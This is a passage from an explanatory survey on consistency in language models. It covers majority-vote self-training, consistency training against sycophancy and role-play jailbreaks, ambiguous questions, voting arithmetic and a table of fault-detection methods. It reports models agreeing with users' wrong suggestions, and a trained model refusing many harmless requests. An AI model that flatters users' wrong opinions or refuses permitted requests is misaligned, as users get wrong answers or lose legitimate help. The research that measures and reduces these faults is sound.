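Rewarding agreement can also correct mistakes, because training on one problem changes how the model answers others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) estimates that when an update covers at least 64 problems, a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Correct majority answers push the model in a common direction, while the effects of wrong ones largely cancel out if their errors are unrelated.

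To test this, Wilson and colleagues started with correct labels and reversed about 30% of them. When they picked which labels to reverse at random, the expected direction of training stayed the same. When they picked by length, penalising the longest correct solutions and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones, the direction turned by more than 90 degrees, so training no longer pushed the model the way the correct labels would have. The amount of error was the same in both cases, but the errors picked by length had a common pattern.

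Wilson and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own majority answers. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in a separate test. After 20 updates, the majority answer was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. On the whole test, majority-answer accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training with an answer key. The run was too short to show whether the model would eventually have collapsed. They expect the method to fail on widely shared misconceptions, because those errors do push the model in a common direction.

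*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to the same influence of one problem on another. In its experiments, collapse was worse with larger training sets and with less confident starting models. Models that started out confident never collapsed.

Shafayat and colleagues preserved most of the gains by stopping training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, so their method still needs a small answer key. They also stabilised training by taking the majority answers from the original model, so the target could not drift. But Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed labels deliver much less of the useful update.

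*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes other safeguards, including one meant to keep a wrong majority from becoming entrenched. It concludes that a model's agreement with itself does not independently guarantee that its answer is correct. He et al. consider external checks more promising, such as running a program or testing a proposed integral numerically. Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee consistency either, since OpenForecaster got worse at the negation check when trained on real events.

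### Training a model to ignore an opinion

Training a model for consistency is safer when it has a fixed answer to match. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used this approach in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The model first answers a plain question, such as which of two options equals 2 + 2. The researchers then add a misleading opinion to the question, such as "I like answer A" when A is 5, and train the model to give its original reply.

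When the user suggested a wrong answer to MMLU questions, Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggestion on 79.5% of them, up from 67.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 89.2%, up from 86.0%. Accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed little, from 81.4% to 82.3% for Gemma and from 90.3% to 89.1% for Gemini. Another version of the method, which matches the model's activations instead of its words, worked about as well for Gemma but had little effect on Gemini.

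A model that gave every question the same answer would do badly in this training because each question has its own target. The targets also stay fixed, so the model can't make the task easier by changing them. However, if the model answers the plain question wrongly, the method teaches it to repeat that wrong answer whatever the user suggests. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites research by Africa and Mani showing that consistency training can worsen harmful tendencies a model already has.

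The training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues used the same method to make Gemini refuse harmful requests disguised as role-play or in other ways. On one test, the success rate of such requests fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, the share that Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce this problem.

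### When should the answer change?

A model can give different answers to the same question and still be correct. The distance from Cambridge to Boston is a few kilometres if both are in Massachusetts, but thousands if Cambridge is the one in England. A model that gives different distances may be interpreting the question differently each time. The most useful reply might be to ask which Cambridge the user means, but a test that accepts only one distance would penalise it.

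Context can also require a different answer. Advice about antibiotics should change if the user is allergic to penicillin, while the answer to a sum should stay the same even if the user prefers option A. Somebody has to decide which details are irrelevant before running an invariance test, and a wrong decision makes the test less valid.

Other requests, such as one for a bakery name, have several good answers, so there is no point in requiring the same one every time. An evaluator can sample many replies to each wording of the request and check whether the mix of names stays about the same. If one wording produces mostly puns and another mostly surnames, the wording has affected the replies, even if every name is acceptable.

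Variation can also improve accuracy when several runs vote. Suppose each run has an independent 60% chance of being right, and all wrong runs give the same answer. The majority of three runs is then right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%.

With five runs, the majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If every run repeated the first, voting would add nothing. If each run had only a 40% chance of being right, voting over three runs would lower accuracy to 35.2%.

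Mehta reports that majority voting improved accuracy by 5 to 17 points in earlier research on single replies, but by at most two points with three runs of an agent. An early wrong step often leads an agent's runs to the same wrong answer, so the runs are not independent. Variation between runs is more useful when there is another way to check the answers. In 27 of the 69 cases where an agent was inconsistent on a hard question, at least one of its ten runs was correct. A reliable checker would find that run, which a majority vote might reject.

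### Which faults can each method find?

The table compares the three methods on the faults discussed so far, for cases where the reference answer is correct and the metamorphic relation is valid.

| Fault | Reference answer | Consistency test | Inspection of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer in every wording | Finds it | Misses it unless the correct answer should change or conflicts with another answer | Finds it if the grader recognises the mistake |
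| A right answer that becomes wrong after rewording | Misses it if the key covers only the original | Finds it if the test includes that rewording | Usually misses it if the original reasoning is sound |
| A right answer from a guess or from errors that cancel out | Misses it | Finds it if the luck fails on a related question | Finds it if the written steps reveal it and the grader notices |
| A right answer with an essential step missing | Misses it | Finds it only if the gap affects a follow-up answer | Can find it, but graders often overlook it |
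| Sound written reasoning that the model did not use | Misses it | May find it if the model argues differently on a related question | Misses it |

A shared misconception is hardest to find when there is no answer key. The model's answers may agree with one another, and a grader with the same misconception will accept the reasoning. A second model may disagree, as Llama usually did with Qwen's consistent errors, but Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies in which leading models made highly correlated mistakes. To catch a mistake that the models share, the evaluator needs evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as a measurement or the actual outcome of an event.
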